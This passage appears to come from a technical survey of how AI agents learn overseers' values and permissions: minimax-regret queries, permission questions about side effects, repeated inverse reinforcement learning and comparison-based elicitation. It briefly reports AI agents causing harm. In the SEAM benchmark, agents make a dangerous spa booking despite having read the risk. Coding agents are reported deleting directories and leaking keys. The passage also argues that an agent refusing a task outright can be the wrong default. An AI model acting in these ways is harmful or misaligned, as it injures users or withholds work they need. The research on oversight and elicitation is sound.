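The gap between 50 and 100 queries in the random MDPs arises because a policy's quality depends only on the real reward function, while what the agent can prove depends on every reward function it hasn't yet ruled out. If A is really worth 3, then B was the best choice from the start and the agent's actual regret was zero before it asked anything, but its maximum regret stays at 5 until the overseer answers. To prove that a policy is best, the agent has to rule out every reward function under which another policy would do better. The robot in the previous section that guessed there was no dangerous speed was in the same position.

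After 50 queries the agent in the random MDPs had a good policy, but only the experimenters could confirm this, because they had generated the true rewards. A designer who is happy with good results on average can limit the agent to 50 queries and accept whatever policy comes out, but one who needs a guarantee has to let it ask the other queries too.

An agent can ask fewer questions if it only has to guarantee a small maximum regret instead of zero. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier apply the method to a system that prompts people with dementia through tasks such as washing their hands. The system learns from a caregiver how to weigh finishing the task against delay and against pestering the person. It needed about 60 queries to find the optimal policy, but only about 12 to cut its maximum regret to a fifth of its initial value.

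### Counting rewards instead of states

The handwashing task has 3,012 state-action pairs, over three times as many as the resource task, but it needed far fewer queries because its reward is a sum of a few parts (for progress, delay, prompts and completion) that depend on only 12 unknown numbers. Sixty queries is five per unknown number. The number of queries therefore depends mainly on what the first section called the reward dimension, and hardly at all on the number of states. *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2011) develops query methods specifically for rewards that are sums like this.

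The amount of computing depends on the same thing. Finding the minimax-regret policy is NP-hard, and the slowest part is the search for the adversary's best reply. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, speed this up by noticing that the adversary would only ever choose a policy that is optimal for some feasible reward function. They call such policies *nondominated*. Once the agent has a list of them, it can check them one at a time, and each check is easy. The difficulty is the length of the list. These are averages for MDPs with 64 states:

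| Reward dimension | Nondominated policies | Time to list them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

Increasing the number of states from 4 to 64 while keeping the reward simple lengthened the list only from about 3 policies to 11. Hardware has improved a great deal since 2010, and *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) cuts the running time by orders of magnitude, so that it grows in proportion to the length of the list, but neither shortens the list.

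The agent can work with only some of the policies. With 256 states and a reward dimension of 6, the first 500 policies gave the minimax regret to within 2%, and each calculation took less than half a second. But a rough calculation can lead to extra questions, because the agent has to add the possible error to its maximum regret before it decides whether to stop. In the handwashing task, an agent that worked from a fixed list of under 5% of the policies needed almost 35 queries to match what another version achieved in 12. The fixed-list agent stopped improving after about 40 queries, with 18% of the original regret left. The better version started with the same list but revised it during the ten seconds or so that the caregiver took to answer, dropping policies that the answers had ruled out and adding new ones.

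### What the guarantee takes for granted

A maximum regret of zero proves that a policy is best only if the true reward function was in the feasible set to begin with. If A could really be worth 20, the agent that calculated a maximum regret of 5 was wrong. The agent will also be wrong if the overseer cares about something that isn't among the features. An office robot whose reward has no term for noise will never ask about noise, but its maximum regret will still fall to zero.

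The agent must also know how its actions change the world. It uses this knowledge to calculate how often each policy visits each state, and those frequencies determine which rewards matter. A robot that wrongly believes its route never passes near a vase gives the vase a weight of zero and asks nothing about it. Regan and Boutilier argue that designers can learn the dynamics from data, whereas rewards need human judgement. That seems reasonable for a handwashing assistant, but much less so for an agent in a new place, which often needs to ask because it doesn't know what an action will do.

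Finally, the method assumes every answer is true. If A is worth 8 and the overseer mistakenly says it is worth less than 5, the agent permanently removes the true value from its feasible set. It then keeps B and calculates a maximum regret of zero, although its actual regret is between 2 and 3. A later section covers how many extra questions it takes to guard against such mistakes.

Most of the tests above used simulated overseers. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) instead asked 26 real people to compare pairs of outcomes for the US system that allocates donor hearts. Each outcome had six measures, such as life years gained per transplant and survival on the waiting list, and participants could also answer "too close to call". Working out how much weight a person gave each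 measure took 39.8 comparisons on average (range 17 to 74). The study excluded people who gave up before the end, which they did after 8.3 comparisons on average.

Zilberstein and colleagues wanted to find the weights themselves, so that hospitals could keep using them as medicine and the supply of hearts change. Minimax regret isn't designed to do that, and in their simulations an adapted version needed more queries than their own method. Their method assumes that a person's preferences are a weighted sum of the six measures. They prove that without some such assumption, the number of queries needed in the worst case is exponential, as it was for bundles in the previous section. The weighted sums predicted only 75.8% of people's answers to ten further comparisons each, although most of the wrong predictions were on near-ties.

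The study also shows that the final decision may need little of this detail. A policy based on the participants' average weights achieved 95% of the value possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current US policy. Giving each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most life years, which requires no elicitation, achieved 92%, but nobody could have been sure of that without asking people how much they cared about everything else.

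### Interviews by language models

Language models can now ask such questions in ordinary conversation, but they are not reliable interviewers on their own. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which 29% of frontier models' attempts to find out a user's preferences produced responses that suited the user less well than a generic response would have. Several recent systems therefore use a language model to hold the conversation and a separate calculation to choose the questions.

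One of these, from *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026), recommends one of 75 investment portfolios. The program keeps 200 weighted guesses about what the client cares about, scores each possible question by how much the answer should narrow down the ranking of the portfolios, and has a language model put the highest-scoring question into words. In tests on five types of client, all simulated by another language model, average regret was 0.278 after one question and 0.038 after five. Two earlier systems started at 0.678 and 0.651, and after five questions each still had more than ten times as much regret as the new one. More questions didn't always help. For some clients, regret went up and down after the early questions, and a simpler version that asked only for comparisons made the better recommendation in the end.

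Bose and colleagues also allow five questions. Their program learns how a user wants an AI system to explain things. Each task has 15 candidate preferences, and a typical user cares about two to four of them. After five questions to simulated users, the program's responses matched 80.8% of what users wanted, compared with 68.5% for a language model that had learned to ask questions through trial and error. The statistical model that chose the program's questions had about 12,000 parameters, and the language model had 8 billion.

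Both systems need so few questions because they start with a lot of information about other people. Tiwari and colleagues use a survey of American investors. Versions of their program without the survey, or without a first phase that looks for what else the client might care about, started with a regret above 0.44. Bose and colleagues' program learns which preferences tend to go together. For example, someone who asks for detailed explanations probably wants worked examples too. As with other Bayesian methods, this works well for typical users, but if an overseer has unusual wishes, the agent will assume they want what other people want on everything it didn't ask about.

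These systems also stop for different reasons than a minimax-regret agent does. *VISTA* (2026), which infers a user's values from a few survey answers, stops when the best remaining question would give less than a set fraction of the information that the best first question offered. *BED-LLM* (2025) also chooses questions by the information it expects from them, and it recommended better films to 200 simulated users than a language model that made up its own questions. But a question can give information without improving the decision. In the three-option example, a question that splits C's range in half gives a full bit of information but has no value, because C can never come first. Tiwari and colleagues' measure comes closer because it counts only information about the ranking, but it would still give some credit to a question about C, which might rank above or below A. None of these stopping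 rules limits how much the overseer could lose.

A language model could also answer the questions in the overseer's place, but so far this looks unreliable. Suppose a model estimates that a user would pay up to $50 for one item and up to $30 for another. If the first costs $40 and the second $25, the user gains $10 from one and $5 from the other, so the second would have to be $5 cheaper for the user to be indifferent between them. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) asks language models for both the maximum prices and this discount, and finds that their answers are inconsistent. Contradictory answers can leave a minimax-regret agent with no feasible reward function. Zilberstein and colleagues gave three language models the comparisons that 13 of their participants had made, along with the participants' written reasons, and had the models predict further answers.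 The best accuracy was 79.2%, compared with 82.3% for the weighted sum.

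## Asking permission for side effects

Regan and Boutilier's agent asks how much its overseer values something. Often an agent only needs to know whether it may cause a *side effect*, a change the overseer didn't ask for, such as a dirty carpet or an open door.

Zhang and colleagues' 2018 model sorts features into three groups. The agent knows that it may change the *free* features, such as its own position, and must never change the *locked* ones. It treats the *unknown* ones as locked until the overseer says otherwise. Let f(s,a) again be the expected number of times that a policy takes action a in state s. The agent maximises f·r as usual, with the extra constraint that f(s,a) = 0 in every state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value.

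In this model, an agent that never asks is as safe as one that does, because it changes nothing without permission. But it may have to take a slow route or give up on the task. An agent that asks has more routes to choose from if its overseers say yes.

### Permissions that could matter

Zhang and colleagues' robot crosses an office to turn off a switch. The office has a carpet, three boxes and three doors, and only door 1 starts open. The times below are invented, as is the last route, which gives the robot a safe way to do its job before it asks anything.

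| Route to the switch | What it changes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Across the carpet | Carpet | 20 |
| Past box 1 | Box 1, door 2 | 30 |
| Past box 2 | Box 2, door 2 | 35 |
| Around the boxes | Door 2 | 45 |
| The long way round | Nothing | 50 |

Each of these routes is best under some set of answers from the overseer. For example, if the overseer forbids the carpet and box 1 but allows everything else, the robot should go past box 2. Zhang and colleagues call such routes *dominating policies*. A feature is *relevant* if any dominating policy changes it. Here the carpet, door 2 and boxes 1 and 2 are relevant, but box 3 and door 3 are not.

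To find the dominating policies, the agent first plans as if the overseer allowed everything. The best route crosses the carpet, so the carpet is relevant. The agent then plans again with the carpet locked, which shows that box 1 and door 2 are also relevant. It keeps locking combinations of the relevant features found so far until it finds no new ones. It skips any combination whose best route it can already work out. For instance, the carpet route is best whenever the carpet isn't locked. Four relevant features have 16 combinations, but the agent solves only five planning problems. Zhang and colleagues prove that this search finds every dominating policy.

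### The best single question

Suppose the robot may interrupt its overseer only once, with a question about k features, each of which gets its own yes or no. It should choose the question with the smallest maximum regret, where regret now means the extra value that a different question about k features could have brought. For k = 2 there are six possible questions in the office, including these three:

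| Question about | Worst case | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Carpet and door 2 | Overseer allows only box 1 and door 2 | 45 − 30 = 15 |
| Carpet and box 1 | Overseer allows only box 1 and door 2 | 50 − 30 = 20 |
| Box 1 and door 2 | Overseer allows only the carpet | 50 − 20 = 30 |

None of the other three does better than 20, so the robot should ask about the carpet and door 2.

The number of possible questions grows quickly (there are 210 ways to choose four features out of ten), but Zhang and colleagues' algorithm avoids checking them all. It starts with one question, finds the worst-case route, which is the one that makes that question look worst, and adds the features on that route to a pool. It then checks the other questions it can form from the pool, and stops when no worst-case route adds a new feature. If the first question is about the carpet and door 2, its worst-case route adds box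 1, and the other two questions formed from the pool add no new features. The robot finds the best question after checking three of the six, without considering box 2. The algorithm can also skip a question that covers no more of an earlier question's worst-case route than the earlier question did.

A simpler greedy method starts with the features on the route that would bring the largest gain and adds more while there is room in the question. An example in Zhang and colleagues' slides shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the best route crosses carpets 1 and 2, and the agent loses one unit of value by avoiding carpet 2, ten by crossing only carpet 3, and twenty by crossing no carpet. The greedy method asks about carpets 1 and 2. If the overseer allows only carpet 3, the agent loses twenty units when it could have lost ten. A question about carpets 1 and 3 has a maximum regret of one.

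Zhang and colleagues tested the algorithm on a 6 by 6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets, over 1,500 trials. The robot preferred walking on carpets, but the left column and the top row never had carpets, so it always had a safe path. It could ask one question before it moved. The algorithm always found a question as good as the one from an exhaustive search. The exhaustive search was so slow that the comparison of running times stops at k = 3.

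The greedy method did nearly as well for small k, and ran faster. When k was close to the number of unknown features, random questions also worked well because they covered almost everything. The algorithm's advantage was largest for intermediate k, when the agent could ask about four of ten relevant features. In a variant where the agent knew how likely the overseer was to allow each change, the greedy method did as well as the algorithm when permission was almost certain, and the choice of question hardly mattered when permission was very unlikely.

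### When the agent has no safe route

The 2018 algorithm needs a safe policy to improve on. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) drops that requirement. The agent asks about one feature at a time until it finds a policy that reaches the goal with permission for every change, or proves that no such policy exists. It tries to keep the expected number of questions low, which requires an estimate of how likely the overseer is to allow each change.

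Suppose the office no longer has the last two routes and the overseer has already forbidden the carpet. Both remaining routes go through door 2, but one also moves box 1 and the other moves box 2. This matches the paper's main example, in which the chance of permission is 0.5 for the shared feature (here the door) and 0.6 for each of the others.

The best order of questions starts with the door. An obvious heuristic is to pick the route most likely to be allowed and ask first about whichever of its features is most likely to be approved. Both routes have a 0.3 chance of being allowed, so a robot using this heuristic starts with a box, say box 1.

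| First question | What happens | Chance | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 2 | Door forbidden: no route exists | 0.5 | 1 |
| Door 2 | Door and box 1 allowed: route found | 0.3 | 2 |
| Door 2 | Door allowed, box 1 forbidden: box 2 decides | 0.2 | 3 |
| Box 1 | Box 1 allowed: the door decides | 0.6 | 2 |
| Box 1 | Both boxes forbidden: no route exists | 0.16 | 2 |
| Box 1 | Box 1 forbidden, box 2 allowed: the door decides | 0.24 | 3 |

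Starting with the door takes 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.7 questions on average. Starting with the box takes 0.6 × 2 + 0.16 × 2 + 0.24 × 3 = 2.24. The door is the better first question, even though the overseer is less likely to allow it, because a "no" about the door means the agent needs to ask nothing more.

Finding the best order exactly takes too much computing in larger problems, so Zhang and colleagues turn the task into two *set-cover problems*. In a set-cover problem, one looks for a few items that include at least one member of every set on a list. The first list here contains the features that each route changes: {door 2, box 1} and {door 2, box 2}. Once the overseer has forbidden something in each of these sets, the robot has proved that no safe route exists. The second list contains the smallest combinations that would block every route if forbidden: {door 2} and {box 1,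 box 2}. Once the overseer has allowed something in each of these, a safe route exists. In an ordinary set-cover problem one can simply pick the items, but the robot has to ask about a feature and learn from the answer which list it counts towards.

Their first heuristic scores each feature by its expected progress on both lists. It multiplies the chance of a yes by the share of blocking sets that contain the feature, multiplies the chance of a no by the share of routes that contain it, and adds the two products. The door scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75, and each box scores 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5, so the robot asks about the door.

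This heuristic can fail when one outcome is much more likely than the other. If the chance of permission is 0.9 for the door but only 0.1 for each box, the door still scores higher (0.55 against 0.5), so the robot asks about it first and needs 2.71 questions on average. Asking about the boxes first would take only 2.09 on average, because both will probably be refused, which would show that no safe route exists. A second heuristic finds this order by also estimating how likely a safe route is and how many questions would remain after each answer.

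The paper's shortcut for listing the blocking sets is flawed because it keeps only sets that share exactly one feature with every route. If there are three routes and each needs a different pair of three features, any two features form a blocking set, but they are also the pair that one route needs, so the shortcut finds no blocking sets. An agent that relied on it would conclude, before asking anything, that a safe route exists. It would still do no harm, because its planner would then fail to find a permitted route.

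In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues used a 6 by 6 grid with five random walls and 10, 12 or 14 carpets, with 200 trials per setting. Both heuristics came close to the smallest possible average number of questions, which was only around two or three. With 14 carpets, computing the exact best question took about 41 seconds each time, and the heuristics took far less. Simpler methods did well only in some conditions. For example, one that worked only on the second list did well when the overseer allowed most things. The second heuristic stayed closest to the best possible result throughout. This included tests on a 10 by 10 grid with 40 carpets, where the benchmark was an imaginary agent that knew all the answers in advance and asked only enough questions to prove its case.

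If the agent proves that no safe policy exists, it stops and tells the overseer. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) points out that stopping is the wrong behaviour for tasks that somebody has to do anyway. If every road to a destination has puddles, a self-driving car's passengers would probably prefer that it splash as little as possible rather than refuse to go. An agent that gets only a yes or no about each feature can't tell which forbidden change would be the least bad.

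### What determines the number of questions

The agent never needs more than one question per relevant feature, however many states there are. The grid with 40 carpets has about 220 trillion states, counting the robot's position, the carpets and the switch, but the agent would need at most 40 questions. In the experiments, the average number of questions stayed below ten.

The agent also has to ask a minimum number of questions, because it can't act until the overseer has permitted changes to every unknown feature its route affects, and it can't give up until refusals block every route. It can therefore need twenty questions in an office with a single route that requires twenty permissions, if the overseer grants them all, or in an office with twenty separate routes that require one permission each, if the overseer refuses them all. All twenty features are relevant in both offices, so leaving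 out irrelevant features doesn't reduce the number of questions.

The computation can become too slow well before the number of questions becomes too large. In the worst case, finding the dominating policies means solving a planning problem for every combination of relevant features, which is 1,048,576 problems for 20 features. Finding the best order of questions is harder still, because each feature may be allowed, forbidden or not yet asked about, which makes 3¹⁴, or about 4.8 million, situations for 14 features. On the large grid, Zhang and colleagues stopped the search for routes and blocking sets after five seconds and chose questions from whatever it had found. Such shortcuts can lead to extra questions, but they don't endanger the overseer's belongings, because the agent still checks its final plan against the permissions it has.

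### Permissions that depend on one another

Both papers assume that permissions don't depend on one another. Zhang and colleagues also consider an overseer who lets the robot open a door as long as it closes the door before it finishes. "May I open door 2?" and "may I leave door 2 open?" are then separate questions. In an experiment with such doors, the robot using the greedy method asked both parts of a two-part question about the same door, whereas the robot using the minimax-regret method asked about the door and the carpet. Closing a door takes only one step, so the robot gains little from permission to leave it open.

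If permissions can depend on any combination of features, the agent may have to plan for as many cases as there are states. One way to avoid this is to simplify in the cautious direction, for example by always closing doors, even where the overseer wouldn't mind them being left open. This keeps the number of questions low but wastes some effort, and it only works if the designer knows which direction is cautious.

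Harmful combinations turn up in ordinary office work. In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built 600 computer tasks in which every page is harmless by itself. In one, a colleague asks an AI agent to book a spa session for a client. The agent can read on one page that the session is in a 40 °C hot tub, and on another that the client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. An overseer asked separately about hot tubs and about bookings for this client could reasonably approve both.

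The general-purpose open-weight and flagship models in the test made the harmful choice in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, but in at most 22% when the user's instruction stated the danger in one sentence. Proprietary models from Anthropic and OpenAI made the harmful choice in at most 3.6% of runs, although some left many harmless tasks unfinished. The models that made the harmful choice had nearly always opened the decisive pages, and they recognised the danger when asked about it, so they had the information they needed to ask the right question but didn't use it.

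In later work on side effects, agents try to learn such combinations from examples. The agent in Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, trains a model to predict from the features of a situation whether an action will do no harm, mild harm or severe harm. It groups similar situations and asks more questions in groups where its predictions were wrong. It chooses between several forms of question based on how much it can learn from each and how much effort each takes. In simulations, the agent needed fewer answers to learn to avoid harm when it received corrections than when it received yes/no approvals.

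An expanded version, *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* (2026), includes a study in which 30 people taught a robot arm to carry a soft toy and a hard box past obstacles. The harm depended on the combination: hitting something fragile was a mild harm with the toy and a severe one with the box. With 5 penalty points for a mild harm and 10 for a severe one, the results were:

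| How the robot chose its questions | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| Adapted both the situation and the form of question | 3.83 |
| Used an earlier method that adapts the form of question | 5.00 |
| Always asked for demonstrations | 10.50 |
| Asked about random situations | 11.55 |

The gap between the first two is smaller than the standard error of the first (1.21), so it could easily be due to chance. The benefit of choosing where to ask is much clearer. Participants found that yes/no approvals took the least work.

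This agent assumes every action is safe until it learns otherwise, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues' agent assumes. It can generalise to situations it never asked about, but it can also be wrong about them, and even the best version still caused some harm after training. That may be acceptable when the harm is a scuffed box, but the approach is poorly suited to tasks where the damage can't be repaired.

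### Hazards missing from the list

The guarantee in Zhang and colleagues' papers covers only changes to features in the agent's description of the world. Zhang and colleagues assume that somebody has supplied this description and that the overseer understands it. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that in practice the description may contain only what the agent needs for its task. They describe a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, a problem discovered only after the product went on sale in Asia. If a cleaner's description includes only dirt, furniture and battery level, it cannot ask its overseer about hair.

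Most of these papers judge an agent by how few questions it asks, so a missing feature also makes the agent look better. Deleting "person on the floor" from the list can only reduce the number of questions. A low count may therefore mean that the agent asks efficiently or that its designers forgot a feature.

Designers can reduce the risk by listing features generously. Even a thousand extra features add no questions if the agent's plans never touch them. As with minimax regret, this helps only if the agent knows how its actions affect every listed feature.

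Another approach is to watch what the agent's actions change. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of AI coding agents misusing files, including deleted home directories and leaked passwords. In 31 of them, an approval request with too little information was part of the cause. Such requests usually show a command but not its effects. A user may approve a routine-looking build command without knowing that it runs a hidden script that reads their private login key.

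Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem that blocks any program trying to read the key and prompts the user about that file, whatever command led to the attempt. It holds all file changes in a separate area until the user reviews them at the end, so the agent needn't ask about each change in advance. The user must still approve reading a secret beforehand, because nobody can undo that. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, users had to step in less often than with ordinary approval requests, and the agents succeeded just as often.

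Here the list of features is complete for files, because every access goes through the filesystem. An office robot can affect the carpet it drives over without going through any such checkpoint.

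## Learning one person's values over many tasks

The robot in the last section asks about one trip across an office. An overseer usually has many tasks to hand over, and much of what they care about stays the same from one task to the next. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) work out how many times an agent must watch its overseer before it can do new tasks the way the overseer would. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring somebody's rewards from their behaviour.

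In this model, the reward in each task has two parts. The agent knows the part specific to the task, such as points for parking a car between two others. It doesn't know the overseer's standing values, such as courtesy to other drivers, which apply to every task. Knowing only the first part, it might park between the two cars but block in the one behind.

### Why one task can't reveal the values

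Suppose the overseer shows the robot how to reach the switch, and takes the 50-second route instead of the 20-second one across the carpet. The robot learns that a clean carpet is worth at least 30 seconds to them. It can't tell whether the true figure is 31 seconds or a whole day, and watching the same trip a hundred times won't help. The difference matters in a task where the detour takes ten minutes. Demonstrations of any single task leave this kind of uncertainty, because infinitely many reward functions make the same policy optimal.

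Adding the same amount to the value the overseer places on every state would not change how they act in any possible task, so this ambiguity is harmless. Amin and colleagues prove that this is the only difference between two sets of values that no task can reveal. The agent can therefore fix the value of one state at zero and learn the rest relative to it.

The other ambiguities can do serious damage in a new environment. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers behaviour that depends only on the average reward over an action's possible outcomes. If those outcomes have different probabilities in the new environment, a reward function that fits everything the agent saw can take any value there. In principle, demonstrations in two sufficiently different environments can remove the ambiguity. In practice, the agent finds a reward function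 under which the demonstrations look nearly optimal. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which such a function fits two environments well but does very badly in a third.

### When the agent chooses the tasks

Amin and colleagues' first result is for an agent that can set its overseer any task. For example, a building has a lobby, whose value the agent fixes at zero, and 20 other rooms with unknown values between −1 and 1. In each room the overseer can stay or move permanently to the lobby. The agent sets a penalty for staying in each room and asks for a demonstration, which here means a full policy stating what the overseer would do in every room. If they would stay in the kitchen despite a penalty of 0.5, the kitchen is worth at least 0.5 to them. The agent then moves each room's penalty to the middle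 of the remaining range of possible values and asks again.

This is binary search on all the rooms at once, so the number of demonstrations is on the order of log(1/ε), where ε is the error the agent will accept in each value. For ε = 0.01, seven are enough. The number of rooms doesn't appear in the formula because each demonstration contains a decision about every room. Seven demonstrations for 20 rooms contain 140 yes-or-no answers, just above the counting minimum of 133. A building with a million rooms would also take seven demonstrations, but the overseer would make a million decisions in each.

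Few agents can rearrange the world this freely. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that picks from a fixed list of environments. This might suit a robotics lab that can easily change an object's weight or friction but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. The agent first goes through the list in turn until its estimate of the person's values is roughly right. After that, it picks the environment where a demonstration would add most to what it already knows.

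After n rounds, the loss in the worst environment on the list is on the order of 1/n. A longer list makes the opening phase longer but doesn't change this rate. The rate is much slower than halving the error each round, partly because the demonstrations are individual runs by an expert who acts with some randomness, so the agent has to average out the noise. In experiments, the agent needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods.

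### When the tasks are imposed

Normally the overseer's work determines the tasks. Amin and colleagues' main result holds for tasks in any order, even one an adversary picks to confuse the agent. For each task, the agent proposes a policy and the overseer examines it. If the policy is worse than the overseer's own by more than ε, it counts as a mistake, and the overseer demonstrates what they would have done.

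The agent describes the overseer's values by d numbers, one per state or, if the reward is a weighted sum of features, one per feature. It keeps an *ellipsoid*, a stretched ball in d dimensions, that contains every set of values the overseer might have, and it plans as if the values at the centre were correct. Each mistake then tells it something definite:

1. Under the values at the centre, the agent's plan was at least as good as the demonstration, because the agent chose the best plan for those values.
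2. Under the true values, the demonstration was better by more than ε.
3. The true values must therefore lie on one known side of a flat cut through the centre. The agent discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what is left.

The new ellipsoid includes much of the discarded half, so for d = 20 each mistake is guaranteed to shrink the volume by only about 2.4%. The total shrinkage is limited because the agent never discards values that are within ε/2 of the true ones on every feature. Such values are too close to the truth to favour a plan that is worse by more than ε. Dividing the total possible shrinkage by the shrinkage per mistake shows that the agent makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes, however many tasks there are.

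Amin and colleagues also prove that every method makes at least on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes in the worst case. Their adversary tests one feature at a time and sets the task's reward so that the agent can only guess whether the feature is worth having. The agent is wrong half the time, and each answer halves the range of possible values for that feature only.

The figures below use natural logarithms and leave out constants, so they show only the rough scale. With the constants included, the proof of the d² log(d/ε) limit gives about 6,300.

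| Setting | Order | For d = 20 and ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses the tasks | log(1/ε) | 5 |
| Tasks imposed: no method can do better | d log(1/ε) | 92 |
| Tasks imposed: ellipsoid method | d² log(d/ε) | 3,040 |
| Tasks imposed: overseer shows single runs | d²/ε², ignoring logarithms | 4,000,000 |

Most of the gap between 92 and 3,040 comes from using an ellipsoid to approximate the region of possible values. If the agent kept the exact region and planned using the values at its centre of gravity, every mistake would remove at least 37% of the volume. The same argument would then give a limit of about 260 mistakes, constants included. However, finding the centre of gravity takes much more computation.

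The last row of the table is for overseers who show one run through the task, as people normally do, instead of a full policy. A single run depends partly on luck, so the agent has to pool a large batch of mistakes before it can safely make one cut. The overseer must also start each run from the state where the agent went wrong, since a run from the beginning might never get there. Four million is a worst-case limit and real tasks may need far fewer, but noise typically changes how these counts grow, from log(1/ε) to 1/ε².

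The more recent *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) limits the total loss instead of the number of mistakes. It describes a junior doctor who recommends a treatment for each patient and then sees which one the senior doctor chooses, without hearing the reasons. The paper gives an efficient method whose total loss, by the senior doctor's standards, stays below 13√d over any number of patients. For d = 20 that is about 58, on a scale where one recommendation can lose at most 2. Some loss is unavoidable, because the first time a choice depends on a particular attribute, the learner can only guess which option the senior doctor prefers. The worst-case total is therefore at least √d, or about 4.5 for d = 20.

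A total loss of 58 allows at most 5,800 recommendations that fall short by more than 0.01, but any number of smaller errors. Sakaue (2026) makes this point about a similar bound in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*. Small errors hardly matter if the losses really are small. But a limit on the total also allows a few large losses early on, which is a greater problem.

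### What a mistake count leaves out

Amin and colleagues count demonstrations, but the overseer also has to inspect every plan to notice the bad ones. If the agent handles 50 tasks a day and each plan takes a minute to check, the overseer spends 50 minutes a day checking, whether the agent makes a hundred mistakes in its lifetime or none. The overseer can't stop after a long run of good plans, because the limit on mistakes doesn't determine when they happen, and an unusual task could cause one after 10,000 good plans.

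Amin and colleagues reply that the overseer only has to say whether a plan is good enough, and that a flaw the overseer doesn't notice is arguably not a mistake. This is reasonable for matters of taste, but much less convincing for harm that is hard to see, such as when the routine-looking build command in the previous section ran a script to read the user's private key.

Inspection could end once the agent had learned the person's values. Amin and colleagues show that if no possible task could make the agent err again, its estimate of every value must be within ε of the truth. But an agent that can't choose its tasks can't make this happen. If it can at least set the task rewards in a fixed environment, it may be able to do so after on the order of d² log(d/ε) tasks, provided that the available plans differ enough in every feature.

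The other drawback is that the overseer gives a demonstration only after the agent has chosen a poor plan. If the overseer reviews the plan before the agent carries it out, the mistake wastes only time. In the version with single runs, however, the agent acts first and the overseer corrects it afterwards, so its mistakes have real consequences. This is acceptable for a badly parked car, but preventing catastrophes, or mistakes that cannot be undone, requires a different kind of guarantee.

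The ellipsoid agent makes these mistakes because it never asks. It acts on its best guess of the person's values, even when a different plan would be better under other values that are still possible. An agent could ask its overseer first in such cases, as several methods based on comparisons do.

### A model of how people compare

Most of this work uses the *Bradley–Terry model* of how a person chooses between two options. If r(A) and r(B) are the values of the options to the person, then

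P(person picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The person picks A half the time if the options are equally good, 73% of the time if A is better by 1, and 99% of the time if A is better by 5. Only the difference in value affects the choice, so comparisons, like demonstrations, can't reveal a constant added to every value. Unlike the overseer in the previous sections, this one sometimes picks the worse option, but the errors follow a known pattern and are common only when the options are close in value.

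Close pairs are therefore expensive. If A is better by 1, the overseer has to compare the pair about 11 times for the majority of answers to be right 95% of the time. If A is better by only 0.1, it takes about 1,100 comparisons. Making the difference ten times smaller makes the count a hundred times larger, which is where the 1/ε² in most bounds on comparisons comes from. (The calculation assumes that each answer is independent of the others. A real person would probably repeat their first answer.)

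### Which pairs to ask about

An early method for picking pairs was to train several reward models on the same answers and ask about the pairs on which their predictions differed most. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) traces this method to 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues, which introduced the standard way of training agents on comparisons.

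Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) do something similar for a language model in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. For each prompt, the model writes 16 responses, and 100 small networks each predict which response in a pair a person would choose. The program then asks a person about the pair for which the predictions vary most. When the prompt was to classify the sentiment of a sentence, it asked for a choice between "positive" and "Neutral." rather than between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

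*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) uses *D-optimal design*, a classical statistical rule. The agent keeps an ellipsoid of plausible reward weights and asks about the pairs that should shrink its volume most.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that such rules choose questions only by how uncertain the agent is, ignoring whether the uncertainty could change which option is better. Suppose the agent estimates that A beats B by 3, give or take 2, and that C beats D by 0.2, give or take 0.5. The first estimate is less precise, but A is better anywhere in its range. The agent should ask about C and D, since either could be better. In Zhao and Jun's example, there are d unrelated pairs, one with a small difference Δ and the rest clear-cut. With a rule based on uncertainty alone, the agent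 needs on the order of d/Δ² answers, because it asks about every pair as often as the hard one. With their rule, it needs on the order of d + 1/Δ². For d = 20 and Δ = 0.1, ignoring constant factors, that is 120 answers instead of 2,000.

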